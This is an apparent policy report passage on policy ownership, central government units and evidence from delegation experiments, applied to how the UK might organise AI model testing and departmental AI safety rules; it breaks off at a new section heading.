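Gailmard and Patty reach a similar conclusion about the legislature, which is made worse off by policy drift, the political science term for results moving from what elected leaders wanted towards what officials want. They don't claim that expertise always justifies this drift. Clerkship may be better if the subject is simple and predictable, or if officials' aims are very far from those of the legislature. AI is neither simple nor predictable, which favours delegation, but how far officials' aims diverge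 is harder to judge from outside.

AI policy could drift in either direction. Testers who care deeply about catastrophic risk might set a threshold that blocks systems ministers would have accepted, or spend their budget on distant dangers when ministers were worried about fraud. Officials who care deeply about modernising public services might approve a model on thin evidence because they believe the benefits are obvious. Both groups could be expert, hard-working and sincere, but neither has a mandate from voters to decide how much risk the public should bear. The bottom-up school faces the same problem when it praises local adaptation, since somebody has to decide which adaptations the public would approve of.

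Elected leaders can limit the loss without taking every decision back. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the official can go ahead without prior approval and the superior can stop the work later, but only by taking on some burden. She intervenes only when the official's choice is bad enough to justify that burden, so the official keeps most of the incentive to work and the superior keeps some control over the worst outcomes. A minister who lets officials approve AI systems, and who can reverse an approval only by publishing the reasons, would be using this arrangement. It works best while reversal is fairly easy. Before a department has built a service around an AI model, the minister can stop the project with a letter. Two years later, the same decision could mean retraining staff, breaking a contract and finding people to do the work by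 hand, so the minister may well accept a choice he or she would never have made.

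## Case studies of policies driven from the centre of government

British prime ministers who lose patience with a department often recruit a few able people to work in or near No 10 on a single task. Much of the evidence on how these teams fare comes from the Institute for Government, a London think tank whose researchers have interviewed many of the people who ran such teams, closed them or had to work around them.

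### Policies that outlived their founders

Ilott, Randall and colleagues (2016), in *Making policy stick*, looked for policies that had kept going after politicians lost interest. Each case had to begin with a government's statement of intent and include deliberate steps to hold attention beyond the normal political cycle. They rejected the teenage pregnancy strategy because society might have been moving that way anyway. They chose four cases, all of which had some success: British climate policy from 2006, British international development policy from 1997, Ireland's anti-poverty strategy of 1997 to 2007, and English policy on rough sleeping from 1990. They interviewed 20 people, including ministers and officials who had been involved.

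Climate policy had already failed once. In 2000 the Labour government launched a programme to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from their 1990 level within ten years. Defra, the environment ministry, had to invite other departments to offer cuts. It based its requests on the trade department's forecasts, which it couldn't improve when others disputed them. The offers totalled a projected cut of 10.6%, more than half of which had happened by 1995. Defra was responsible for the policy but had no authority over the departments that had to act.

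In 2006 the government created the Office of Climate Change, a unit based in Defra that worked for several departments and was known to have the prime minister's support. By then the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was calling for a climate law, and Labour ministers didn't want to be the only ones against it. The unit gave every department the same analysis and drafted what became the Climate Change Act 2008. The act set an emissions target for 2050, required the government to cap emissions for each five-year period, and created an independent committee that reports to Parliament. A government that rejects the committee's advice on a cap must publish its own analysis, and many of the interviewees doubted that the advice's opponents in the Treasury could produce one.

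The law made ministers return to climate policy. Interviewees said the coalition government weakened climate policies after 2010, but officials then had to write a new plan because another limit fell due in 2016. They also pointed out that ministers could ignore the committee without consequence, even if it reported every year that Britain was off track.

The rough sleeping case is less clear. In 1999 Tony Blair's government set up the Rough Sleepers Unit under Louise Casey, who came from the housing charity Shelter. She reported to a department's permanent secretary but answered to No 10 for results. The unit cut rough sleeping by two-thirds, meeting its target a year early. In 2002 the government folded it into an ordinary directorate. A lower-ranking official then took charge of rough sleeping, nobody set a target for further cuts, and the department was too weak to win arguments over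 welfare reform.

Some interviewees dated the policy's decline from that move. Others disagreed, and the figures support them for several years. The official count fell from 1,850 people in 1998 to 464 in 2009. Officials from the old unit were still in the team in 2011, telling newcomers to leave a working approach alone. The count then doubled from 1,768 in 2010 to 3,569 in 2015, though it used a new method, so the two series are hard to compare. An ordinary directorate without a champion could apparently keep numbers low, but it couldn't protect the policy when bigger departments worked against it.

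Rank was also a problem in Ireland, where the official who led the anti-poverty office was too junior to settle disputes between departments. British development policy, by contrast, got its own department, with a cabinet minister, a permanent secretary and a seat in spending negotiations. Ilott and colleagues thought a dedicated department was among the institutions most likely to keep a government focused, because it creates senior people with an interest in continuing the work. They also warned that reorganisation is expensive. Boris Johnson abolished the development department in 2020, four years after they published.

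### What happened to the central units

Casey's unit copied the Social Exclusion Unit, which Blair set up in the Cabinet Office in 1997 to deal with linked problems such as poverty, crime and bad housing. The Social Exclusion Unit was influential while Blair took an interest in it. The Institute for Government's *Special advice*, a guide for people a prime minister asks to lead such a unit, traces the unit's loss of influence to its move into the deputy prime minister's department. One of the unit's most ambitious projects, a 20-year plan to revive poor neighbourhoods, faded as the ministers and officials behind it changed jobs.

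By 2006 the government was reconsidering the Social Exclusion Unit's future, which left it unclear who would hold departments to 27 promised actions for vulnerable young adults, as CYP Now's *Politics* reported. A successor, the Social Exclusion Task Force, lasted until November 2010, when its functions passed to the Office for Civil Society, according to WordDisk's *Social Exclusion Unit*. A department that resented the 27 actions could have avoided them by waiting.

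The Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, which did long-term planning for Blair and Gordon Brown, closed in the same year. Ilott and colleagues thought that no later government had created a lasting replacement. But some of the unit's former staff had set up strategy units in departments, so part of its way of working survived in places that a new prime minister was less likely to reorganise. The Office of Climate Change instead became the strategy team of a new energy and climate department, although it could no longer serve ministers across government.

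Ilott and colleagues concluded that special units are good at starting things and usually last a few years at most. Other departments cooperate with them because the prime minister is paying attention, and stop when that attention ends. They advised deciding at the outset which department would inherit the work.

### A weak centre, separated from delivery

The case for running a policy from the centre depends on the centre being strong, and the institute's later work casts doubt on this. *Policy making in the real world* (Hallsworth, Parker and Rutter, 2011), which drew on interviews with 50 senior civil servants and 20 former ministers, found that bodies such as the Strategy Unit had drawn radical thinkers into the centre, away from the people who knew the subject, dealt with the affected groups and had to carry out the policy. One official described a civil service in which some people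 kept the machine running while others came in to reform it. Ambitious officials also had a reason to prefer new initiatives, because a small improvement to something that already works rarely gets anyone noticed.

A former minister told Hallsworth and colleagues that the Treasury, the Strategy Unit and the transport department might all be making transport policy at once. But they also cited research by Edward Page and Bill Jenkins, who found that central units had surprisingly little effect on policy and that officials rarely mentioned these units when describing their daily work. The interviews may therefore exaggerate the centre's importance, since senior people see much more of it than their juniors do.

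The Institute for Government's Commission on the Centre of Government published its conclusions in *Power with purpose* in 2024. No 10 had about 350 staff, five times as many as under Margaret Thatcher, and the Cabinet Office had grown from 6,260 staff in 2010 to 15,290 in 2023. The commission still judged both weak, because the extra staff had made it less clear who was responsible for what. Many of them claimed to speak for the prime minister. A former No 10 adviser complained that these staff could demand information from departments but had no power to use it to change anything.

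The commission's clearest example is "levelling up", Johnson's promise to help poorer regions catch up. Although this was a central aim of his government, ministers took more than two years to publish a plan. By then the Treasury had set departments' budgets, in 2020 and 2021, so the plan could contain only what those budgets allowed.

Permanent secretaries also have trouble with orders from the centre, because they answer to their own minister, the cabinet secretary, the prime minister and Parliament, and must choose between them when their demands conflict. The commission noted that they could treat a central reform as a fad and wait for its sponsor to leave, which was reasonable when the Cabinet Office had had 13 ministers since 2010.

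*Power with Purpose*, the commission's report, recommended merging No 10 with the policy side of the Cabinet Office and leaving other departments to do whatever they could themselves. Flinders (2024), in an article with the same title, cautioned that a series of reviews had treated the weakness of the centre as self-evident. Many of the commission's witnesses had worked in No 10 or the Cabinet Office, so they would have noticed the centre's failings more than those of departments. Witnesses with long experience of running prisons, for example, might have asked for a centre that interfered less.

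### Four attempts to drive policy from the centre

The table compares four British attempts, all with strong political backing at the start.

| Case | Who started it | Who owned it in the civil service | How long strong backing lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, 2001 | Tony Blair | Four departments owned the targets, and the unit chased them | About four years | A method that later governments revived |
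| Big Society, 2010 | David Cameron | A Cabinet Office team owned parts of it, and nobody owned the whole | One to two years | A social investment fund, and a youth programme that closed in 2025 |
| Government Digital Service, 2011 | Francis Maude, minister for the Cabinet Office | The service owned the government website and common standards, and departments owned most online services | About four years | The website and the standards |
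| Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, with Boris Johnson's backing | The business department | About a year | Vaccine contracts, and functions that other public bodies took over |

Blair created the Delivery Unit to speed up his public service reforms. *The art of delivery* (Clement, 2022) calls it a "nexus of power" between No 10 and the departments. Michael Barber, a former adviser to the education secretary, ran it. Civil Service World's *Special delivery* says the unit tracked 17 published targets in four departments, which remained responsible for meeting them. Blair met regularly with the minister and the permanent secretary to review the figures. According to the Centre for Public Impact, the Treasury was suspicious at first because it already oversaw the targets, but the two bodies agreed to work closely together.

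The unit therefore added leadership backing to policies that departments already owned, so it is a poor model for a policy without an owner, where there would be nobody to summon to the meeting. The method also had a drawback. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied health targets in this period, described ambulance services that altered their recorded response times to meet an eight-minute target.

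After Barber left in 2005, the unit took on all of the government's priorities, and the Institute for Government judged that it became less effective. Cameron's coalition closed it in 2010 and regretted doing so. Dunton (2017) reported in *New research* that the government had reversed the decision within two years, and that eight similar units had recently closed in places including Australia, Chile, Tanzania and Wales. Johnson later moved the British unit back into No 10 and restored its old name.

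The Big Society was Cameron's plan for charities and volunteers to take on more of what the state did. It was prominent enough in 2011 that *One Year On* (Adonis, 2011) gave it a chapter alongside constitutional reform and cuts in public spending. But no department could have said what finishing it would involve. The Office for Civil Society, the Cabinet Office team that had just inherited the remains of Blair's social exclusion work, looked after some of its programmes. Nat Wei, Cameron's adviser on the idea, worked unpaid and left in 2011. Liverpool, one of four pilot areas, had pulled out a few months earlier, blaming cuts to its funding. The parts that lasted longest had their own organisation and money. One was Big Society Capital, which invests in charities and social enterprises and drew much of its money from forgotten bank accounts.

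The Government Digital Service had more authority. Maude, who held his post for five years, gave the Cabinet Office the power to block departments' larger technology spending, and the service advised on what to block. Other departments therefore had to clear this spending with the service. Its staff could also build technology themselves, and in 2012 they launched GOV.UK, which replaced many separate government websites.

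The Government Digital Service did much worse when it needed departments to adopt its work. Its identity system, Verify, was meant to let people prove their identity once and then use any government service. The tax authority kept its own system, and by early 2019 Verify had 3.6 million users against a target of 25 million for 2020. Maude and the service's head, Mike Bracken, had both left in 2015. In 2024 the institute's commission still called the service "exceptional at producing citizen-focused products", but found that departments followed many of the Cabinet Office's wider standards only when they chose to. Later that year ministers moved the service to DSIT, which has since been broken up.

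Each of these cases depended on one or two people. Panchamia and Thomas (2014), in *Civil Service Reform in the Real World*, studied four earlier civil service reforms and warned of leadership too personal to survive a handover. Barber, Maude and Bracken all led in this way. The digital service survived its handover better than the Delivery Unit, probably because millions of people used its website every week and no minister could close the site without replacing it.

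### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The Vaccine Taskforce is the best argument for bypassing ordinary departments. In spring 2020, when nobody knew whether a Covid-19 vaccine would work, Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, an investor in new drug companies, to chair a team of industry specialists and officials. She reported directly to him. The team backed seven candidate vaccines of several types because most might fail, and on 8 December 2020 Britain became the first country to start giving people a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial.

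The taskforce used more of the usual government structures than its reputation suggests. It belonged to the business department, whose permanent secretary was accountable for its spending. Ministers still had to agree to contracts, but a small panel drawn from the departments concerned could give that agreement in one meeting, an example of Elinor Bowen's tactic of packaging clearances. The taskforce also left part of the job to organisations that had existed for years. The medicines regulator approved the vaccines, and the National Health Service gave the injections.

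NHS Test and Trace, which ran in the same months to find infected people and their contacts, makes it harder to credit the bypass alone. It responded to the same emergency, was also run by an outsider who reported to Johnson, and had a budget of £37 billion over two years, far more than the vaccine programme. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2021 that there was no clear evidence of its overall effectiveness. The commission criticised the government for building a national system staffed by expensive consultants when local public health teams had done such work for over a century. Buying vaccines suited a small expert team because it involved a few dozen large decisions, whereas tracing contacts involved millions of small ones in places such a team did not know.

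Testing advanced AI models is closer to buying vaccines, and the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) openly copied the Vaccine Taskforce in 2023. Its chair was an investor who reported directly to the prime minister. The other sort of AI safety policy, making sure departments use AI safely, is closer to contact tracing, and a taskforce would probably do it badly.

Even for model testing, the vaccine programme had advantages that AI testers lack. Daily death figures kept ministers' attention on vaccines, and the harm from each week of delay was visible. AI incidents attract attention for a few weeks at a time, and a minister who postpones a test may never learn whether the delay mattered. An AI disaster could create the same urgency, but officials would then be building the programme after the harm it was meant to prevent.

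By December 2020 the government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on vaccines, including the cost of giving them, more than a hundred times AISI's starting budget. The vaccine companies also wanted to sell, whereas AISI depends on voluntary access, which a bigger budget can't guarantee.

The taskforce's goal is the hardest part to copy. Formally, it had three goals: to obtain vaccines for Britain, to help get them to other countries and to prepare for future pandemics. Only the first had a number that the public could follow, and it dominated the others. A government could count the advanced models it tests before release, but testers can reach a high count with shallow tests, much as ambulance services met their eight-minute target. Ministers' real aim is to prevent serious harm, but a year without a disaster doesn't prove that the testers prevented one.

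A taskforce could still do AI safety work well if the work has a clear end point, such as building a secure computing facility or recruiting 50 specialists in six months. Testing has no end date, because companies keep releasing models. The Vaccine Taskforce's third goal illustrates the risk of giving a taskforce open-ended work. In 2022 the government split the taskforce's functions between a health agency and an office for the life sciences industry, and Bingham complained that the state was losing the expertise it would need for the next pandemic.

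### The dispute over levers

In December 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that whenever he pulled a lever, regulations, consultations and arm's-length bodies slowed down the result. A few weeks later Paul Ovenden, his former director of political strategy, argued that power had drifted from elected ministers to a "stakeholder state" of campaigners, regulators and lawyers. Other former No 10 advisers had been blaming the system for years. Dominic Cummings, who worked for Johnson, described much of government during Covid as "largely Potemkin meetings", staged for show while small groups made the decisions elsewhere.

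Wes Streeting, then the health secretary, said in January 2026 that such complaints amounted to an excuses culture, and that ministers who lacked a lever could build one. Labour had a majority of more than 150 and could have changed almost any law that stood in its way.

Much of the dispute comes from treating the prime minister and the government as the same thing. Parliament gives most legal powers to secretaries of state, who run departments, and very few to the prime minister. Starmer and Streeting could therefore both have been right, Starmer that little happened when he gave an order and Streeting that a minister in charge of a department could get things done. If so, the prime minister's main way to get a policy carried out is to choose a minister who wants it, give that minister the money, and replace them if nothing happens.

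The history of climate policy gives some support to Streeting. Between 2000 and 2006, Defra could get very little cooperation from other departments. By 2008, under the same party and much the same rules, the government had passed a demanding climate law, mainly because the opposition had begun competing with it on the issue and the prime minister visibly cared. Starmer's supporters could reply that passing a law is easier than carrying it out, and that the interviewees thought the act put too little pressure on ministers to deliver.

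Some of the bodies that slow a prime minister down also protect what an earlier one decided. The climate committee is an arm's-length body, and ministers must explain themselves if they reject its advice. It helped the policy survive governments that cared less about it. If a prime minister removed every obstacle of this kind, an AI safety programme would be easier to start but also easier for the next prime minister to stop.

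The complaint about levers explains little about Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful AI models. Consultations and regulators can delay a law once ministers have decided what it should contain, but they don't prevent a government with a large majority from introducing a bill.

### Judging ownership in hindsight

Most of this evidence comes from people who already knew how the policies had turned out. Ilott and colleagues picked policies that had enjoyed some success. The seminars that Hallsworth and colleagues drew on began with policies that members of the Political Studies Association, a body of academics, had judged successful. Choosing cases this way helps to show how a success came about, but it provides little evidence about whether failures had the same features.

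Suppose governments launch 40 policies from the centre and give 30 of them a special unit. If the units make no difference and one policy in five succeeds either way, six of the successes will have had a unit and two will not. A researcher who studies only these eight successes, and so misses the 24 failures that also had a unit, will find that three-quarters of the successes had one and may recommend units to everybody.

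When a policy succeeds, it is especially easy to conclude afterwards that it had a clear owner. The Big Society had a minister, a team in the Cabinet Office and a budget for some of its programmes. If it had flourished, writers might well have praised the Office for Civil Society as its owner. If the Vaccine Taskforce had backed seven vaccines that all failed, they might have blamed the fact that its chair answered to the prime minister while its officials answered to the business department. The same problem affects judgements of "political clout", which Ilott and colleagues thought a policy's home department needed, because their interviewees knew that the housing department was weak largely from having watched it lose.

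Comparisons within a single case are more convincing because they include a failure as well as a success. Climate policy had a nominal owner before 2006 and a unit with the prime minister's support afterwards, and the result changed. But the opposition's position changed at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Vaccines and contact tracing were handled under the same prime minister in the same emergency, though the two tasks were very different.

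How successful a policy looks also depends on when it is judged. In 2016 a separate development department looked like a way to make a policy last, but the department was gone by the end of 2020. An ordinary directorate seemed to be keeping rough sleeping under control in 2009 but no longer did by 2015. Hallsworth and colleagues avoided ranking policies by their results partly because there is no agreed time to measure them.

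Many more cases exist. *Tracking Delivery*, the Institute for Government's study of delivery units, noted that most writing on the subject already consisted of case studies or something close to them. A better test would be to record who owns each policy before anyone knows the outcome. A researcher could list every AI safety commitment the British government has made since 2023, including the forgotten ones, and note which had a named official, along with that official's rank, number of staff posts and budget. Someone else, who hadn't seen those notes, could check in 2030 which commitments the government had kept.

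## Field experiments and statistical comparisons on ownership and leadership support

In the 1980s the World Bank started making adjustment loans, which lent governments money in return for economic policy changes such as liberalising trade or selling state companies. Many borrowers took the money but changed their policies little. A popular explanation was that these governments had never regarded the reforms as their own. The Bank's evaluators judged each loan after it closed, so researchers could compare governments' ownership of the reforms with the loans' results across dozens of countries.

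### Ownership of World Bank reforms

Johnson and Wasty (1993), in *Borrower Ownership of Adjustment Programs and the Political Economy of Reform*, studied 81 loans that the Bank made to 38 countries between 1980 and 1988. They rated how far each government owned its reform on four points:

- who took the initiative in designing the reform and carrying it out, and whether the Bank paid despite the government's reservations
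- how far the key policymakers agreed on the problem and the remedy
- whether top leaders showed political will, through public statements and early action
- whether the government tried to build support outside central government

They then compared the ratings with the grades the Bank's evaluation department gave each programme, on a scale from highly satisfactory to very unsatisfactory. Omotunde Johnson (2005) reports in *Country Ownership of Reform Programs and the Implications for Conditionality* that ownership and success were significantly and positively correlated.

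The rating does not measure ownership inside a civil service. Its third point is leadership backing, but none of the four measures whether a particular ministry had the staff and budget to do the work. A government could score well on all four and still have no official in charge.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Johnson and Wasty warned that the argument can become circular if people infer ownership from success. Omotunde Johnson's account mentions no step to keep the raters from knowing how a loan had turned out, and the loans were years old, so it is safest to assume the ratings were made in hindsight.

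If raters know how the loans turned out, even a little hindsight bias can produce a correlation between ownership and success. Suppose that 60 of 100 loans succeed and that governments truly own half of the successes and half of the failures, so ownership makes no difference. The raters mistakenly rate one in five of the unowned successes as owned, and one in five of the owned failures as unowned. The loans they rate as owned will then have a success rate of 69%, against 50% for the rest.

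Omotunde Johnson also cites Tony Killick and his co-authors, who concluded in 1998 that ownership, or the lack of it, had decisively affected how far governments carried out reforms in 18 of 21 countries. They too knew the countries' records when they judged ownership.

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, predicted whether adjustment loans would succeed without rating ownership. They used four facts about the borrower: whether voters had elected its government, how long that government had been in power, how many political crises it went through during the reform, and how ethnically divided the country was. These facts came from yearbooks and existing datasets, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a government had been committed to the reform. Of the 272 loans they started with, all completed between 1980 and 1995,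 220 had enough political data to analyse.

In the 182 cases with the fullest data, about 74% of loans to elected governments succeeded, compared with 57% of loans to other governments. Failed programmes averaged 0.23 government crises, compared with 0.08 for successful ones. In Dollar and Svensson's model, the chance of success was 95% under a newly elected government and about 65% under an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years.

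Predictions based on the four facts were correct 75% of the time. That is only about 11 percentage points better than predicting success every time, since 64% of the loans succeeded.

The evaluators who judged the reforms knew who governed each country and might have favoured elected governments. Dollar and Svensson thought this unlikely because the Bank's publications at the time praised China and Pinochet's Chile. They also got similar, slightly weaker results when they used changes in inflation and the budget balance instead of the evaluators' judgments.

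Dollar and Svensson's most useful finding for a prime minister is that neither the Bank's preparation nor its supervision had any detectable effect on whether a reform succeeded. The Bank's staff spent an average of 101 weeks supervising each loan that failed and 69 weeks on each that succeeded, and attached about the same number of conditions to both. Supervision looks harmful in these figures only because staff spent more time on loans that were in trouble. The finding of no detectable effect comes after correcting for this with features such as a country's population and region, which affected how much time the Bank spent but, they argued, not whether the reform succeeded.

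The corrected estimates are very imprecise, so they don't rule out that preparation helped as much as the uncorrected comparison suggested. Still, the Bank's extra effort didn't visibly rescue reforms that lacked support at home. An office in No 10 that responds to a reluctant department with more targets and progress meetings is trying much the same thing.

The comparison is limited because a prime minister can replace a reluctant technology secretary, a power the Bank didn't have over a borrower's finance minister.

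### Autonomy in Nigeria and Pakistan

Ownership includes the authority to carry out the work, which researchers have measured more convincingly than ownership as a whole. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. They took completion rates from independent engineering assessments and surveyed the organisations responsible about how managers treated their staff. They defined autonomy as how much say officials had in shaping and carrying out policy, and how freely they could use their own judgement.

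Organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on monitoring and incentives completed less. In the working-paper version, Rasul and Rogger (2013) put the difference at 18% more for each standard deviation of autonomy and 14% less for each standard deviation of incentives and monitoring. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an organisation from the average.)

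One measure came from engineers and the other from officials, which removes much of the circularity in the ownership ratings. But Rasul and Rogger didn't decide which offices got autonomy. Managers may have given more autonomy to offices that already worked well and watched the struggling ones more closely, as the World Bank did with its failing loans. Good performance would then be causing the autonomy, at least partly.

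*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) found a similar pattern in Ghana's civil service and attributed some of monitoring's poor results to projects without clear targets. This makes sense because a manager who can't define the result beforehand has to monitor something else, such as hours or paperwork, and staff will then produce that instead.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment to test cause and effect. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officials in 26 districts who bought routine supplies for public offices. Normally, a procurement officer arranged a purchase and sent the papers to a government accountant, who had to approve payment and could keep asking for more documents.

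The experiment shifted some of that authority. Officers in the autonomy group got more cash to spend without prior approval, and their accountants had to work from a fixed list of documents. Another group could earn bonuses for good value, a third got both changes, and a fourth got neither. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9% without reducing quality. Autonomy was assigned at random, so the result can't be explained by managers giving it to their best offices.

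Giving officers autonomy saved more money where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, and did little where the accountant was prompt. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment has a reason to charge more, and an officer who finds a bargain may lose it while waiting for approval. Taking power away from a slow accountant removes both problems.

Bonuses had the opposite pattern, lowering prices only where the accountant didn't cause delays. An officer who can't control when a purchase goes through can do little to earn a bonus, so paying one is mostly a waste of money. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which delegation increases effort most when a superior would otherwise interfere, though the Punjab accountants interfered mainly by being slow.

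The nine per cent effect was measured over a limited period, and the long-term effect could differ. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, raises the possibility that procurement jobs with more autonomy might attract dishonest applicants over time. It recommends pairing greater autonomy with rigorous audits after purchase.

A safety test is a clearance point for a welfare department that wants to use a language model, much like the accountant's approval in Punjab. The testers could keep the test and still give the department most of what the Punjab officers gained by publishing a fixed list of what they need and a deadline for their reply.

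Replacing the test with a later audit would be much riskier. When an office overpays for paper, the public loses a little money and an auditor can correct the officer afterward. But if a language model has been leaving important facts out of claimants' letters for a year, some people will already have gone without payments they were due. Checks before use are worth some delay when the harm is serious and hard to undo, and the Punjab experiment didn't involve purchases that could cause such harm.

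### Which improvements American cities kept

A government can also test an idea, find that it works, and then fail to keep it. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit in the British Cabinet Office, helped American cities rewrite letters and emails to residents, such as reminders about unpaid traffic fines. Each trial randomly assigned residents to different versions. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up all 73 trials that met their criteria, run in 30 cities from 2015 to 2019. Over a year starting in 2021, they asked the departments whether they had kept using a tested version.

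The cities kept using a tested version in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%), although these ideas had unusually good prospects for adoption. They were cheap, and the city staff who helped to design them would also have been in charge of adopting them. The team tried to test only what a city could plausibly adopt. The lawyers and communications staff had already agreed, so Pressman and Wildavsky would have considered the necessary clearances complete.

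| Feature of the trial | Share of cities that kept a tested version | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The city already sent that letter or email before the trial | 67% | 12% (new letter or email) |
| The trial had one of the largest effects | 38% (top third) | 17% (bottom third) |
| An original staff contact still worked there | 33% | 19% (contact had left) |
| The city had a larger population | 32% | 22% (smaller cities) |
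| The city had a certificate for using data well | 30% | 24% (no certificate) |
| The result was positive and statistically significant | 30% | 25% (other results) |

When DellaVigna and colleagues considered these factors and the type of message together, only the first factor was statistically significant. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 trials that altered an existing letter or email, and kept the new message in six of the 52 trials that created one.

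Their explanation is organisational inertia. If a city already sends a reminder about unpaid fines, it has an address list, a mailing date and a postage budget. Once an official changes the wording, the new version goes out every month without a further decision. For a new reminder, someone has to decide to send it again after the trial ends, and then find the staff and money. The low figure for new messages came entirely from cities that stopped sending anything, not from cities that went back to an older version.

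Forgetting was probably not the cause, because several of the staff still remembered the trial years later, and in 14 of 15 cases they recalled the results correctly. Evidence did seem to influence which version a city chose. In six trials with several new versions, the city later adopted one, and in five of the six it chose the most effective. Cities used the evidence to improve letters they were going to send anyway, but good evidence rarely persuaded a city to start sending one.

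The gap was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so the cost of paper and postage for new letters probably doesn't explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it seems to be more than a difference between cities, though better-run cities may have had more existing letters. With every available control added, including the policy area and the seniority of the city's staff, the gap was 60 percentage points, slightly larger than the 55 in the simple comparison.

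However, cities were not randomly assigned to already have a letter. A city that was already pursuing unpaid fines had shown that it cared about them, and it might have kept an improvement for that reason. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that prior beliefs of this kind could explain part of the gap. Twenty-one trials is also a small number to base an estimate on, though a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

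DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict the results. On average, they expected existing letters to have an advantage of 11 percentage points. The government workers among them predicted 22, which was closer but still less than half the actual gap. The forecasters all overestimated how much the strength of the evidence would matter.

If every city had kept the versions that worked, the outcomes they were trying to improve, such as the share of residents who paid on time, would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points instead of about 0.9.

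The figures on staff are weaker evidence about ownership. Cities kept a tested version 33% of the time when someone who had worked on the trial was still there, compared with 19% when no one was, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. A named official may well help a policy survive, but 73 trials are too few to establish that.

### Support from the top

There is much more research on leadership support than on routines, but it is weaker. In 2006 the political scientists Sergio Fernandez and Hal Rainey reviewed research on large organisational changes for points of agreement and identified eight factors, including support from top managers, a clear plan, enough resources and support from outside the organisation. They noted that in government, support from the top often has to come from senior career officials as well as political appointees.

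Rainey and Fernandez acknowledged in *Patterns of Successful Organizational Change* (2010) that the underlying research consists mainly of case studies. These share the hindsight problem of the British cases, and a boss also has good reason to be publicly associated with a project that is already going well.

A later survey, *Managing successful change in the public sector*, asked 680 consultants who worked for Italian public bodies about the eight factors. They mostly agreed with Fernandez and Rainey. They considered a clear vision and plan and the commitment of top managers central, and resources less important. The sample is large enough to be a good measure of what consultants believe. But senior managers generally hire the consultants, so the consultants see a lot of senior managers and very little of the staff who later have to find the money.

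DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed city employees about 25 trials in which a new version had worked but the city hadn't kept it. They also surveyed 45 city policymakers who had taken no part in the trials. Each respondent judged which of seven kinds of help would do most to get a successful version adopted. Both groups rated priority from decision-makers above funding, staffing and training. Stronger evidence and simple reminders came last.

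These are still opinions, and people find it easier to blame the leadership for an unsent letter than to blame themselves. But the opinions fit the adoption figures. Existing letters kept going out without a mayor's attention, while new ones needed somebody with enough authority to assign the staff and postage. If this is right, a leader's backing helps most when the leader uses it to make a new task part of somebody's regular work, which may take only one decision. The leader's enthusiasm would matter less after that.

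The loans offer the only evidence here on leadership that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the leaders. Dollar and Svensson counted government crises from published records and found many more of them in failed reforms. A crisis can drive out a reform's supporters, but it can also paralyse a finance ministry or frighten off investors, so the count is a rough measure of leadership continuity and a poor measure of how much any leader cared. Isolating the effect of a leader's backing would require a much more specific comparison, such as one between similar programmes in the same department where a minister kept visiting some and stopped visiting others.

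### Applying the results to AI model testing

Most of these studies concern work that many offices do in similar ways. A national programme for testing AI models is a single small body. Few people can judge its work, and its findings can embarrass companies or delay a minister's project. Punjab's 9% and the cities' 55 percentage points are therefore unreliable guides to the results to expect from such a programme.

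Cities dropped most new letters to residents, although the letters were cheap and nobody opposed them. It doesn't follow that governments will drop AI testing, which is expensive and has opponents. A testing body has directors, researchers and a budget to defend, whereas nobody's job depended on a new letter after the trial. Opposition can even help a programme survive for a while, because a minister who closes it has to explain why, while a city can stop sending a letter without explanation.

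The same results apply more directly to testers' reports on language models. These reports give departments evidence, but American cities rarely started something new because of good evidence. A department would probably use a report more if its buyers had to attach it to the form they already complete for every large technology purchase. If officials have to remember to look for the report on a website, even excellent testing could have little effect on what departments do.

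The evidence on autonomy is harder to apply to the testers because their work is harder to check. An engineer can see whether a Nigerian project is complete, and anyone can look up the price of paper in Punjab. But if a team with complete freedom over its tests ran easy ones and reported that everything passed, a permanent secretary might not notice for years. Autonomy for testers therefore requires someone who can repeat a sample of their tests, the equivalent of VoxDev's later audit. The shortage of specialists will make that person hard to find.

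The World Bank's loans resemble AI testing most closely in their politics. Cutting import taxes hurts businesses with friends in government, much as refusing to buy an unsafe model would. But the predictors that worked across 67 countries, such as whether voters chose the government, are the same for every department in Britain, so a prime minister can't use them to choose between the Cabinet Office and a line department.

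Rules on the safe use of AI inside departments are a better match, because dozens of departments repeatedly make similar decisions. A government could test the effect of routines on its own AI policy. Suppose the Cabinet Office wants a safety check on every new AI system. It could add the check to the existing purchase form for a randomly chosen half of the systems and create a separate review for the other half. A year later, someone who doesn't know which group each system was in could count how many had a proper check before anyone used them.

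If the gap were as large as in the American cities, 20 systems in each group would probably be enough to show it, since about 13 systems in one group would have the check, compared with two in the other. If the true rates were 40% and 25%, the Cabinet Office would need about 150 systems in each group. It would also have to look at the quality of the checks, because people can easily tick a box on a familiar form without reading the question.

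## Audits of whether departments carried out AI directives

American federal agencies have received instructions about AI since 2019, and outsiders have checked whether the agencies carried them out. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) was the first systematic check. It covered two executive orders, which are binding instructions from the president to agencies, and one act of Congress.

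### Forty-five requirements

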